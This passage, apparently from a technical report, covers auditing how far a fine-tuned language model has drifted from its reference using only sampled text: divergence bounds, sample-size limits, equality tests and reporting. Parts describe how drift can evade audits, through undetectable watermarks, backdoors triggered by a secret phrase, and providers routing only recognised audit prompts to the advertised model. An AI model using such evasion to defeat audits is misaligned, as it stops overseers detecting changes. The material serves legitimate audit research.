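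This part of the bound is much looser than necessary. Changing every score by at most δ changes each of the formula's two terms by at most αδ, so the critic's exact value falls short of D_α by at most 2αδ, which is only 4δ at order 2. The sampling term is harder to reduce because large ratios make the averages noisy. The theorem also can't be used to choose a sample size, because Sreekumar and Kato specify c only up to an unknown constant.

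### What the theory establishes for text

Consistency, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples grows without limit, is the easiest property to establish for text. The cases that Birrell and colleagues prove include any two distributions over a bounded region, such as distributions of embeddings scaled to a fixed length. The estimate then converges to the divergence between the embedded outputs, provided that the auditor uses a large enough network, finds its best weights and collects enough samples. If that divergence is infinite, the estimate eventually exceeds any given number. But the auditor can't work out from consistency alone how many samples are enough.

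A convergence rate also requires the log ratio to be smooth. Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, prove that with k neurons in one hidden layer and n samples from each distribution, the error falls like k^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2). This is the best possible rate in n, and it doesn't worsen with the number of dimensions. The same rate applies to the squared Hellinger distance, KL and χ², which correspond to orders ½, 1 and 2, so the difference between these orders is in the constants.

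Texts of limited length form a finite set, and Sreekumar and Kato note that their theorem covers finite sets of outcomes. So the n^(−1/2) rate can in principle hold for text if the density ratios are bounded, but the constant could be enormous. If two texts have nearly the same embedding but very different density ratios, the critic has to change steeply between them, which may require a network with a great many neurons.

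Without a smoothness assumption, the number of samples needed depends on the number of possible texts. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (2026) studies the Rényi entropy of a distribution over N outcomes, which equals ln N minus the distribution's Rényi divergence from uniform. At order ½, the number of samples an established estimator needs for a fixed error grows like N²/ln N. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token texts. Estimating the divergence for full responses is therefore feasible only if similar texts have similar density ratios.

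The finite-sample guarantees of Birrell et al. and Kim et al. hold for text without assumptions about the policies. They require only independent samples and a critic class with bounded scores and weights. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts do not count as 1,000 independent samples, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other.

A finite-sample guarantee about D_α itself requires the conditions of Sreekumar and Kato, which often fail for language models. With a filter or top-p sampling, B may not be finite, and in long responses, small changes per token can make B very large. An auditor who receives only text can't check B or δ.

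## What a sample-only estimate can and cannot certify

An auditor who checks a policy against a drift limit can raise an alarm, concluding that drift is at least some value X, or give a clearance, concluding that it is at most X. The variational formula suits alarms, because every critic's exact value is a lower bound on the divergence. A low value doesn't justify a clearance, because it can also result from a poor critic or a sample that missed a rare output. Kim and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in privacy auditing, where data alone can certify a violation but certifying compliance requires assumptions.

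### Building a valid alarm

The auditor first trains a critic g and freezes it, then collects fresh outputs from both policies so that memorised training outputs can't inflate the result. With g fixed, the only unknowns are a = E_π e^((α−1)g) and b = E_ref e^(αg). Above order 1, the critic's value is (α/(α−1)) ln a − ln b, so to bound it from below the auditor needs a lower confidence limit on a and an upper one on b. Between orders 0 and 1, the coefficient of ln a is negative, so both limits must be upper ones. For KL, a lower limit on the average of g under π replaces the first term.

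If each limit fails at most 5% of the time, both hold at least 90% of the time. This is true even if the two samples depend on each other, as they do when both policies answer the same prompts. Within each sample, though, the outputs must be independent, which in practice means one response per prompt.

The upper limit on b is harder to get. By Markov's inequality, a sample average of positive numbers exceeds 20 times its true mean at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. But the average can easily be far too low if the sample misses rare, huge values, so an upper limit on b requires a known maximum for the critic's scores. Hoeffding's inequality then adds a margin proportional to the largest possible exponential. With scores between −5 and 5, order 2 and 10,000 reference outputs, that margin is about 270, so the certified bound is at most 10 − ln 270 = 4.4 nats, however good the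 critic is.

A yes-or-no critic avoids this loss because the binomial distribution gives exact limits on how often it flags an output. Suppose the frozen critic flags 300 of 10,000 fine-tuned outputs and none of 10,000 reference outputs. Using these observed rates directly would give an infinite divergence for KL and every higher order. The one-sided 95% limits put the fine-tuned rate at 2.72% or more and the reference rate at 0.030% or less. The divergence between two yes-or-no distributions grows as their rates move apart, so substituting the limits for the observed rates gives a valid lower bound at every order.

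| Order | Lower bound with 95% limits (nats) | Lower bound with 97.5% limits (nats) | Lower bound with 95% limits and 0 flags in 100,000 reference outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| 1 (KL) | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 3.25 |
| ∞ | 4.51 | 4.28 | 6.81 |

The bounds in each column all follow from the same two limits, so they hold simultaneously whenever both limits hold. The joint confidence is at least 90% with 95% limits and at least 95% with 97.5% limits.

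The last column shows that extra reference outputs are worth collecting here. Collecting ten times as many fine-tuned outputs instead, with the same 3% flagged, would raise the order-2 bound only from 1.23 to 1.33 nats.

### No alarm can exceed ln N

Larger samples can raise a lower bound on drift, but only slowly. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit for any method, with or without a critic, that computes a lower bound on KL(π‖π_ref) from N ≥ 2 reference outputs. If the bound is valid with probability at least 1 − γ for every pair of policies, then for every pair it is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4γ. This holds even if the method has complete knowledge of the fine-tuned policy.

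The proof replaces the reference with a mixture that contains a little of the fine-tuned policy:

π_mix = (1 − 1/N) π_ref + (1/N) π

Every output is at least 1/N times as likely under π_mix as under π, so the ratio π/π_mix never exceeds N and KL(π‖π_mix) is at most ln N. The rule must also be valid for this pair, so when the N outputs it is given come from the mixture, it returns more than ln N with probability at most γ.

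We can sample from the mixture by drawing each output from the reference with probability 1 − 1/N and from the fine-tuned policy otherwise. All N outputs come from the reference with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least ¼, and they are then distributed exactly like an ordinary reference sample. So if the rule returns more than ln N with probability f on reference outputs, it does so with probability at least f/4 on mixture outputs. The probability on mixture outputs is at most γ, so f is at most 4γ.

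*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same ceiling for a rule that uses only samples from both distributions, which are all the auditor has. Both papers cover only KL. Two extensions to Rényi divergences, derived here, use the same kind of mixture.

- **Every order.** Because π/π_mix never exceeds N, D_∞(π‖π_mix) is at most ln N, and so is the divergence at every lower order. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the ceiling of ln N applies at every order.
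- **Orders below ½.** Now mix a 1/N share of the reference into the fine-tuned policy, and let N count fine-tuned outputs. The ratio π_ref/π_mix is then at most N. The formula for swapping the policies gives D_α(π_mix‖π_ref) = (α/(1−α)) D_(1−α)(π_ref‖π_mix), which is at most (α/(1−α)) ln N. Below order ½ this is lower than ln N. At order ¼ it is a third of ln N.

The drift over a long response can easily exceed what samples alone can certify. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens, but a million outputs from each policy can certify at most 13.8 nats, or 4.6 at order ¼. Certifying 20 nats would take at least 485 million reference outputs. If the output probabilities are available, 100 responses are enough to estimate the same KL divergence with a standard error of about 0.6 nats, assuming the log ratios are normally distributed.

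A simple critic can come so close to the ceiling that a more elaborate one could hardly improve on it. If a frozen yes-or-no critic flags all N fine-tuned outputs and none of the N reference outputs, the 95% limits give a lower bound of about ln N − 1.1 nats on KL and on every higher-order Rényi divergence.

The ceiling of ln N is also high enough for an estimate to exceed realistic limits and raise an alarm. With 404 or more reference outputs, for example, the ceiling is above a limit of 6 nats. But the auditor can't certify how far beyond the limit a heavily drifted policy has gone.

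An estimate without a guarantee can exceed ln N and may be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose such an estimator for mutual information. It is the difference between two estimated entropies, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They also found an error in an earlier proof that a neural estimator of KL needs only a modest number of samples. The proof applied Hoeffding's inequality with the range of the scores when it should have used the range of their exponentials.

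### Why samples can't give a clearance

A reliable clearance test would have to detect every policy that exceeds the drift limit. Such a test could be given a batch of outputs from an unknown source and a fresh batch from the reference. It should clear the unknown batch if that batch also came from the reference, since the drift is then zero, and reject it if it came from a policy over the limit. The result would therefore show which of the two policies produced the batch.

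*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) uses this argument to show that any privacy guarantee that is easy to verify from samples is also easy to break. For drift, if even one policy exceeds the limit but produces samples that look like the reference's, then samples alone cannot certify that a model is within the limit.

Suppose a policy copies the reference, except that it emits the extreme string Kwa and colleagues found once in 100,000 responses. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 90% chance of missing the string, even though D_2 is about 1,317 nats. More generally, a sample of N outputs has at least a one in four chance of missing a behaviour whose probability is 1/N or less.

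For order ∞, Gilbert and McMillan prove that no finite number of samples is enough. They consider an output with probability about e^(−A) under one distribution and e^(−2A) under the other, a ratio of about e^A. Distinguishing this case from a harmless one takes on the order of e^A/A samples, and A can be arbitrarily large, so no sample size covers every case. They say that many of their results extend easily to Rényi privacy.

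KL is less sensitive to a rare output, but it can also be large when nothing in the sample shows it. In the example above, the extreme string contributes only 0.013 nats. If the policy instead emitted, just as rarely, one particular string of 100,000 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference, KL would be 11.5 nats. A rare output can add less to KL when responses are ordinary. If the reference gives every response a probability of at least e^(−L), a new behaviour with probability ε adds at most about εL nats.

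Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, show how badly an estimate can fail when nothing limits L. For any estimator of entropy, any sample size and any margin of error, they construct a distribution for which the estimate is almost always off by more than that margin. The distribution contains a component so rare that the sample will probably miss it, but so extreme that it determines the entropy. They give similar examples for mutual information and KL divergence.

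At orders below 1, a rare behaviour that the samples miss can add only a little to the divergence. If a policy copies the reference except for a share ε of its outputs, D_α is at most (α/(α−1)) ln(1−ε), which at order ½ is approximately ε for small ε. However, a different construction makes sample-only estimates fail at these orders too.

Suppose the reference produces K strings with equal probability, and the fine-tuned policy produces only a secret, randomly chosen 1/m of them, also with equal probability. The density ratio is m on the chosen strings and zero elsewhere, so D_α is ln m at every order. But if no string repeats among the fine-tuned outputs, they are a random set of distinct strings, distributed exactly as the reference's outputs would be if none repeated. No test can then tell the two apart, even with unlimited computation and complete knowledge of the reference.

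With K = 2^100 and m = 2^20, the drift is 13.9 nats at every Rényi order. Repeats become likely only after about √(K/m) outputs, or roughly a trillion.

McAllester and Stratos prove a related limit on lower bounds for entropy that are computed from how often strings repeat in a sample. With N outputs, a 95% confidence bound stays below ln(40N²) at least about 90% of the time. Against a reference with K equally likely strings, KL is ln K minus the fine-tuned policy's entropy, so an upper bound on drift requires a lower bound on entropy. For K = 2^100 and a million outputs, the lowest upper bound on drift that an auditor could usually certify is about 38 nats.

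Reinforcement learning is unlikely to select a random subset of strings. It mostly favours responses with features that affect the reward, and a critic may be able to learn those features too. The construction shows that a clearance depends on this kind of assumption about how training changes text, and the samples can't confirm the assumption.

### Watermarks as hidden drift

Some text generators do select outputs in a way meant to look random. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) constructs watermarks that only the holder of a secret key can detect. In the simplest scheme, the key defines a function that turns each response into b random-looking bits, and the model keeps drawing responses until all b bits are zero, which happens for about one response in 2^b. If the prompt allows enough variety, the resulting policy for a fixed key is close to the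 hidden-fraction policy with m = 2^b, and its drift is about b ln 2 nats at every order.

That scheme takes about 2^b draws per response, so the main scheme generates the response piece by piece instead. The model first samples normally until the text contains enough randomness. This opening and the key then determine a random-looking number for each later step, which decides what comes next. Across all keys, each continuation keeps almost exactly its original probability, but a given key and opening allow only one continuation.

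Christ and colleagues don't calculate the drift, but it follows from their construction. The key raises the probability of each continuation it selects to 1, so KL equals the entropy of the continuation under the reference. For a 500-token response with 1 nat of entropy per token and a 100-token opening, KL is about 400 nats.

"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" proves that no polynomial-time test without the secret key can tell the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, even if the test chooses its own prompts. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Undetectable watermarks are a computational version of the hidden-fraction policy, so no critic that is feasible to train will detect the drift at any Rényi order.

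In the hidden-fraction case, the samples contain no evidence until strings repeat. With a watermark, the samples may already contain evidence, but finding it without the key takes too much computation. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, defines undetectability only against efficient tests because statistical undetectability is impossible.

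This kind of hidden drift also does no harm that an auditor could detect with an efficient test. The survey notes that an undetectable watermark preserves quality by any efficiently computable measure, because a measure that showed a drop in quality would detect the watermark. For the same reason, the watermark can't noticeably change how often the model shows any behaviour that an efficient classifier recognises. A model can therefore drift 400 nats from its reference with no visible change in behaviour.

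A sample-only estimate can miss some hidden changes. Christ and colleagues cite earlier work that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks. If a backdoor responds only to a secret phrase, testing on ordinary prompts gives no information about what the model does when someone uses that phrase.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The most direct assumption is a limit on the density ratio. If no output is more than B times as likely under the fine-tuned policy as under the reference, then drift is at most ln B at every order, without any samples. Samples can tighten this. Kim and colleagues prove that, for orders above 1 and with probability at least 1 − γ,

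D_α ≤ (1/(α−1)) ln [ Ẑ + B^α √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)) ]

where Ẑ is the average of w^α over n reference outputs. The formula uses the exact ratio w for each output, so it needs output probabilities as well as a limit on the ratio.

For best-of-16, B is 16 and the true D_2 is 2.11 nats. If Ẑ equals its expected value, 10,000 outputs give an upper bound of 2.46 nats with 95% confidence, slightly tighter than the 2.77 nats from ln 16 alone. If the auditor knew only that B was at most 148, the formula would give 5.7 nats, looser than the 5.0 nats from ln 148 alone. Matching the precision of the first case would then take about 74 million outputs.

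The limit B has to come from knowledge of how the policy works, as it does for best-of-n and for filters. A developer could also build a limit into decoding. If decoding never gives a token more than 1.01 times its reference probability, D_∞ over 500 tokens is at most 5.0 nats. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee such a limit. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy has a D_∞ of at most 10 nats, but training may not find that policy.

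Restricting the family of possible distributions can also make a confidence interval possible. Pichler and colleagues obtain one for entropy by assuming that the density lies within a known, bounded region and has a known limit on its slope. Removing either assumption makes the interval impossible again. They note that such assumptions come from outside the sample and that no test on the data can confirm them. For text, a limit on slope would mean that responses with similar embeddings have similar probabilities. A single unsafe line in an otherwise unchanged program could violate this assumption.

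Gilbert and McMillan show that verifying pure differential privacy becomes possible if every output has some minimum probability and the auditor has a description of the algorithm, even an untrusted one. The number of samples they need grows as the inverse square of that minimum, which is impractical for full responses but reasonable for a few common labels. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1,000 of 10,000 reference outputs and 1,100 of 10,000 fine-tuned outputs. The auditor can then conclude, with at least 90% joint confidence, that the behaviour is at most 1.21 times as common in the fine-tuned model as in the reference. This limits the increase in one behaviour, but the auditor can't use the data-processing inequality to extend the limit to full responses.

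Access to output probabilities helps an auditor more with detecting large drift than with ruling it out, because an average of exact probability ratios, including path-level ones, can still miss a rare, enormous ratio. For detecting large drift, access to the reference's probabilities alone removes the ln N ceiling, because the auditor no longer needs reference samples.

As described earlier, the auditor can train a copy of the reference to imitate the fine-tuned policy's text. To obtain a guarantee, the auditor mixes the copy equally with the reference, so that each log ratio to the reference is at least −ln 2, and caps the log ratios at 40. Neither change can raise the exact average above the true KL. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 1.6 nats at 95% confidence for 1,000 fresh outputs from the fine-tuned policy.

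In the example with 20 nats of drift, the mixing reduces the amount the auditor can certify by at most 0.7 nats. If imperfect imitation reduces it by another 2, the auditor can expect to certify about 15.7 nats from 1,000 outputs. With text alone, the auditor could certify no more than 13.8 nats from a million outputs.

### How Rényi privacy audits divide the work

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result of a computation. In the Rényi version, D_α between the output distributions for any two datasets that differ in one record must stay below a stated limit. For neural networks, the usual method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise during training. A proof gives an upper bound on D_α based on the amount of noise. An audit looks for a lower bound above that upper bound, which would reveal a mistake in the proof or the code.

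*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) says that black-box tests can't in general establish that a system is differentially private, because the privacy limit has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every output. Passing such tests can raise confidence in a system, but the guidelines say that belief in its privacy should still rest mainly on mathematical argument.

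The audit by Kim and colleagues was consistent with the proof. It estimated the divergence at 0.87 and 0.95 nats on the two image datasets, below the proven limit of 1 nat at order 2. If these estimates are accurate, the limit is nearly tight, but they are not lower confidence bounds.

Kim and colleagues suggest turning an estimate into a bound by subtracting ln(1/γ)/(α−1), which at 95% confidence is 3.0 nats at order 2 and 12 nats at order 1.25. Their highest neural estimate at order 2, across all settings, was 2.75 nats, so none of the order-2 results would certify any privacy loss after the subtraction. The rule also doesn't strictly apply to a critic, because its proof uses Markov's inequality on an average of exact density ratios. A critic's estimate can also be too high because the reference average is too low.

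Sample size was also an obstacle. With 500 losses from each side, an assumption-free audit can confirm at most ln 500, or 6.2 nats, which is less than the 10 nats allowed at their weakest privacy setting.

Sreekumar and Kato propose an audit that reports a violation only if the neural estimate exceeds the privacy limit by a margin that covers sampling error and the critic's imperfect fit. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 2 exp(−n^τ), where the auditor chooses τ between 0 and 1 and a higher τ requires a wider margin. Sreekumar and Kato also bound the chance of missing a violation.

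Both guarantees require the conditions of the underlying deviation inequality, including a known bound on the density ratios. Sreekumar and Kato consider this bound a mild assumption because differential privacy itself requires bounded ratios. But a system that lacks the privacy it is claimed to have may have unbounded ratios, which is the case a clearance has to rule out.

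## Checking the estimator and when a simpler test is enough

A drift estimate can be too low because the critic is weak, or too high because the auditor collected the two sets of outputs differently. To look for such errors, the auditor can run the whole procedure on policies with a known divergence, then check that the estimates for the real policies agree with one another. An auditor who only needs to know whether a model has changed can often find out with a statistical test on a few hundred outputs, without estimating drift.

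### Policies with a known divergence

The simplest control compares the reference with itself. The auditor collects two sets of reference responses to the same prompts, trains a new critic to tell them apart and evaluates it on held-out prompts. The true divergence is zero at every order, so the estimate should be close to zero or slightly negative. A clearly positive value means training data leaked into the test set, or the two sets differ in some trivial way, such as an extra space at the end of each response in one set. To catch the second problem, one set should pass through the same servers and code as the fine-tuned policy's outputs. Repeating the control with fresh samples shows how far above zero the estimate rises by chance.

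Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, included this control in an audit of companies that host an open-weight model. The researchers sent 600 requests for one-token answers across 12 fixed prompts, sorted the answers into categories, and estimated the KL divergence from a trusted reference with known probabilities. Small samples bias this estimate upward even when nothing has changed, so they simulated the bias and subtracted it. The corrected estimate was −0.0007 nats for the developer's own service, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.019, and between 0.12 and 0.57 nats for six other providers.

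A critic that gives every output the same score would also pass this control, so the auditor also needs controls with a positive divergence. Best-of-n policies are convenient because their divergence has a formula when no two responses tie in reward. To make ties rare, the auditor should use a finely graded reward and prompts that call for long answers, which seldom repeat.

| Control | D_½ (nats) | KL (nats) | D_2 (nats) |
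|---|---|---|---|
| Reference against reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.51 | 1.84 | 2.11 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| Added sentence, 0.1% against 10% | 0.09 | 0.37 | 2.38 |

If the estimate for best-of-n is too low, the cause may be the representation or the training. To tell which, the auditor can give the critic a single input, u, the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score below the given one. The log density ratio is then ln n + (n−1) ln u. If the critic succeeds with u but fails with embeddings, it needs a better representation. If it fails with both, it needs better training or more data. This control also reveals swapped arguments, because swapping them raises the KL divergence for best-of-16 to 12.2 nats.

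Best-of-n has no very large density ratios, so a planted mixture is a harder test. In the planted mixture, shown in the last row of the table, both sides start as reference outputs. The auditor picks a sentence that the reference never produces and adds it to one output in 1,000 on the reference side and one in ten on the other. The density ratio is then 100 for outputs with the sentence and 0.9 for the rest. An estimator can do well on KL here and still fail at order 2. But with 10,000 outputs per side, only about ten reference outputs contain the sentence, so even the optimal critic has a standard error of about 0.3 nats at order 2.

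Once the critic detects an obvious planted sentence, the auditor can plant something subtler, such as one unsafe line in a program, or place the sentence past the embedding model's input limit. Lowering the share of altered samples until the critic no longer detects them gives a detection limit for that kind of change.

### Consistency between estimates

For the real policies, nobody knows the true value, but the estimates still have to obey the rules for Rényi divergences.

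Estimates of the Rényi divergence should never fall as the order rises, though they did in the privacy audit by Kim and colleagues. A fall larger than the sampling error usually means that the higher-order estimate has missed rare outputs. It can also mean that someone used the formula of Birrell and colleagues without multiplying by α. A lower confidence bound at one order is also valid at every higher order, so the auditor can reuse it wherever the bound computed at the higher order is smaller.

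Coarser features should not raise the estimate. If a critic that uses only response length gives a higher value than one that uses embeddings, the embedding critic has missed something. This can easily happen. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) mixed texts from two OpenAI models and compared mixtures that differed by a small share of items. With 22,000 texts per sample, word counts revealed every difference of 3%, while a one-number summary of sentence embeddings revealed differences of 10% but none of 5%. The remedy is to add the coarse feature to the critic's inputs and evaluate the new critic on fresh outputs.

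The estimate should double when each item is a pair of independent responses instead of a single response. To check this, the auditor takes each policy's responses to two independently drawn prompts, joins them into one item, and trains a new critic on the pairs. A new critic is needed because adding two scores from the old one would double its exact value automatically. If the estimate less than doubles, that suggests the estimator levels off at high divergences, perhaps because of the score limit or too little data. Pairing unavoidably adds some noise. For best-of-16 at order 2, the target rises from 2.11 to 4.22 nats, and the optimal critic's standard error rises from 0.04 nats with 10,000 responses to 0.22 with the 5,000 pairs they form.

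Song and Ermon proposed the last two checks for estimators of mutual information. They also proposed a third, that the estimate should be zero when the variables are independent. They tried all three on images, estimating the mutual information between an image and its top rows. For the data-processing test, they added a second copy of the image with fewer rows showing, which should leave the value unchanged. For additivity, they used two unrelated images.

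| Estimator | Zero for independent variables | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, which can't exceed the log of the batch size | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Donsker-Varadhan critic | Passed | Failed on handwritten digits | Failed |
| Critic with clipping in the reference term | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Separate generative models of each distribution | Failed | Failed on colour photographs | Passed |

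None of the estimators passed every test. All three that use critics failed additivity except when very few rows were visible. With more rows, they gave about the same value for two images as for one. This is a serious concern for drift estimation because the Donsker-Varadhan critic is the KL case of the method described here. The generative approach instead did badly when there was little information to find. Training a copy of the reference to imitate the fine-tuned policy is close to the generative approach, so an auditor who does this may find it worthwhile to compare the copy's estimate with the critic's when drift is large.

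Even an estimator that passes all three tests can be wrong. One that always returns half the true value would pass, and so would one that always returns zero.

### Comparing the critic with exact log ratios

In the most informative check, the auditor runs the text-only procedure on a similar model whose token probabilities are available, such as an open-weight model fine-tuned with a similar reward. The auditor then computes the exact log density ratio of every test output.

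If the critic is good, its scores plotted against the log ratios lie close to a line with slope 1. The height of the line doesn't matter, because constants cancel in the formula. A slope below 1 means the critic underestimates large changes, which makes the bound looser. Above order 1, the outputs with the largest ratios affect the bound most, so the auditor should check those most closely.

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for two of the outside providers, because these returned log probabilities. The text-only estimates were 0.295 and 0.125 nats, compared with 0.308 and 0.171 from log probabilities. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one-token answers in a few categories and divergences well below 1 nat. The providers also supplied the log probabilities, so the comparison is not fully independent.

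A procedure that detects drift in a similar model may still miss it in the model under audit, which may have drifted differently. But if it misses drift in the similar model, its results on the audited model are probably unreliable too.

### Testing only whether the model has changed

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether a model has changed, not by how much. A customer may want to know whether a provider has quietly replaced a model, or a regulator may want to know whether a deployed model is still the one it approved.

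A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets of outputs come from the same distribution. It computes a statistic that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true, and the auditor can estimate it by repeatedly shuffling which output belongs to which set. The test's power is its probability of detecting a given change. These tests need so few outputs because the statistic doesn't have to estimate density ratios.

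In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured the similarity of two responses by counting the positions where they have the same token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is large when responses from the same source resemble each other more than responses from different sources. The test detected light fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model (42 training steps on 1,000 examples) more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

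Dima and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a single feature, such as word count. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) embedded the texts and counted the reference texts whose nearest neighbour in the combined sample was also a reference text. Their p-value formula did not reliably control false alarms on embeddings of real text, but computing the p-value by shuffling the labels did. They tried the test on human and GPT-4 abstracts and on hallucinated answers, not on fine-tuned models.

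These tests assume a fixed sample size. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that repeating such a test as data arrive, and stopping at the first rejection, produces too many false alarms. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a betting scheme. A scoring function rates some behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and gives both models the same prompts. If the original model's response scores b and the current model's scores b′, the auditor multiplies the wealth by

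1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

where φ is a small neural network trained only on earlier prompts. If the two models behave identically, this factor averages 1, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as it does.

| Test | Outputs per model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens, Gao, Liang and Guestrin | 250 (10 for each of 25 prompts) | Median power of 77% against compressed and watermarked models |
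| Word count, Dima and colleagues | 11,000 | Detected 97% of 3% differences between mixtures and no 2% differences |
| Nearest neighbours, Zakharov and colleagues | 250, on synthetic data | Best of five tests for changes in spread, but weaker than the kernel test for changes in mean |
| Betting on toxicity scores, Richter and colleagues | Up to 2,000 | Detected almost 80% of cases for the least-changed models, with false alarms below 5% |

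The rows aren't directly comparable, because a small difference between mixtures is much harder to detect than a change that affects every response.

Newer audits mostly test whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. Reinforcement learning may leave such knowledge largely intact, so these results are weaker evidence that the method would detect fine-tuning. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that a provider may recognise an audit's prompts and send only those to the advertised model.

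Honest providers cause a different problem because they choose temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties without announcing them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether any legitimate configuration could have produced the responses. They score how surprising each response is under the advertised model, adjust one temperature to fit the whole batch, and count the responses that remain very surprising. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights but needs only text from the provider.

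With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% share of substituted responses at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. On long responses, it detected this substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the responses came from the older model. When Mei and colleagues calibrated adapted versions of the kernel test and another established test to the same range of configurations, neither had any power against the 10% substitutions they tried.

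### Why a small p-value does not measure drift

A p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the difference between the models. Dima and colleagues compared two OpenAI models using 22,000 texts from each and got a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁹⁵. The test statistic was 0.183, so at some threshold the share of texts below it differed between the models by 18.3 percentage points. With 220 texts from each model, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, a difference of t in the probability of any behaviour implies a KL divergence of at least 2t², which here is only 0.067 nats.

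A policy can also drift very far from its reference without producing a small p-value. If it emits the extreme string once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 probably won't contain it. Right after reinforcement learning, a test of exact equality is hardly informative anyway, because the developer already knows the model has changed.

Some statistics, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), do estimate a distance that doesn't depend on the sample size. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that one provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original, in MMD, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But MMD doesn't bound optimisation pressure either. If a policy changes a share ε of its outputs and otherwise copies the reference, its MMD is at most 4ε², whatever the new outputs are. A policy that emits the extreme string 1% of the time therefore has an MMD of at most 0.0004, while its D_2 is about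 1,330 nats.

The nearest-neighbour statistic comes closer to a Rényi divergence. Zakharov and colleagues show that its limit is a function of the order-2 divergence of the reference from the pooled outputs of both models. With equal sample sizes, the pool gives each output at least half the probability that the reference gives it, so this divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Any two models whose outputs barely overlap therefore give almost the same value.

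A highly sensitive test can be misleading because it can detect changes that barely affect the model's output distribution at normal temperatures. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which several tokens tie as the most likely next token, and samples at a temperature near zero. A tiny change in the weights can break such a tie, and the test detects the change when one model produces a token that the other doesn't.

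### What a tolerance adds

With enough data, a test of exact equality detects differences too small to matter. Adding a tolerance of ε changes the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "a difference of at most ε". Richter and colleagues measure the difference as the largest gap in average φ over their class of networks, and divide each betting factor by e^ε. If the true distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

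They set the tolerance ε by measuring changes that an auditor would accept. For toxicity, the strictest tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected all five models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. For translation, they used 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. After 100 samples, the test detected a switch to a better translation model in nearly all runs.

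A rejection then means that the behaviour has changed by more than the auditor accepts, which is more useful than knowing only that it has changed. It still implies little about drift in nats. The loosest toxicity tolerance was 0.076, the distance to a model trained to refuse less, and exceeding it guarantees only that the KL divergence is at least about 0.012 nats. A failure to reject doesn't show that the change is within the tolerance. Richter and colleagues also note that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

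If the drift limit is set in nats, the auditor can use it as the threshold and raise an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on D_α exceeds it. This test requires a critic and the checks above.

### Reporting template

Readers can't easily interpret or repeat a drift estimate without knowing the choices behind it. The table lists what to report, with an invented example. The example uses the earlier yes-or-no critic, which flagged 300 of 10,000 fine-tuned outputs and no reference outputs. The held-out value is about three times the confidence bound. Because the critic flagged no reference outputs, a higher score limit would raise the held-out value further but would not change the bound.

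| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Order and direction | D_2(π‖π_ref) in nats, joint over prompts, with the model before reinforcement learning as the reference |
| Prompts | Random sample of user requests, the same for both policies, one response per policy |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, no removal of unlikely tokens, at most 1,000 tokens, no system prompt |
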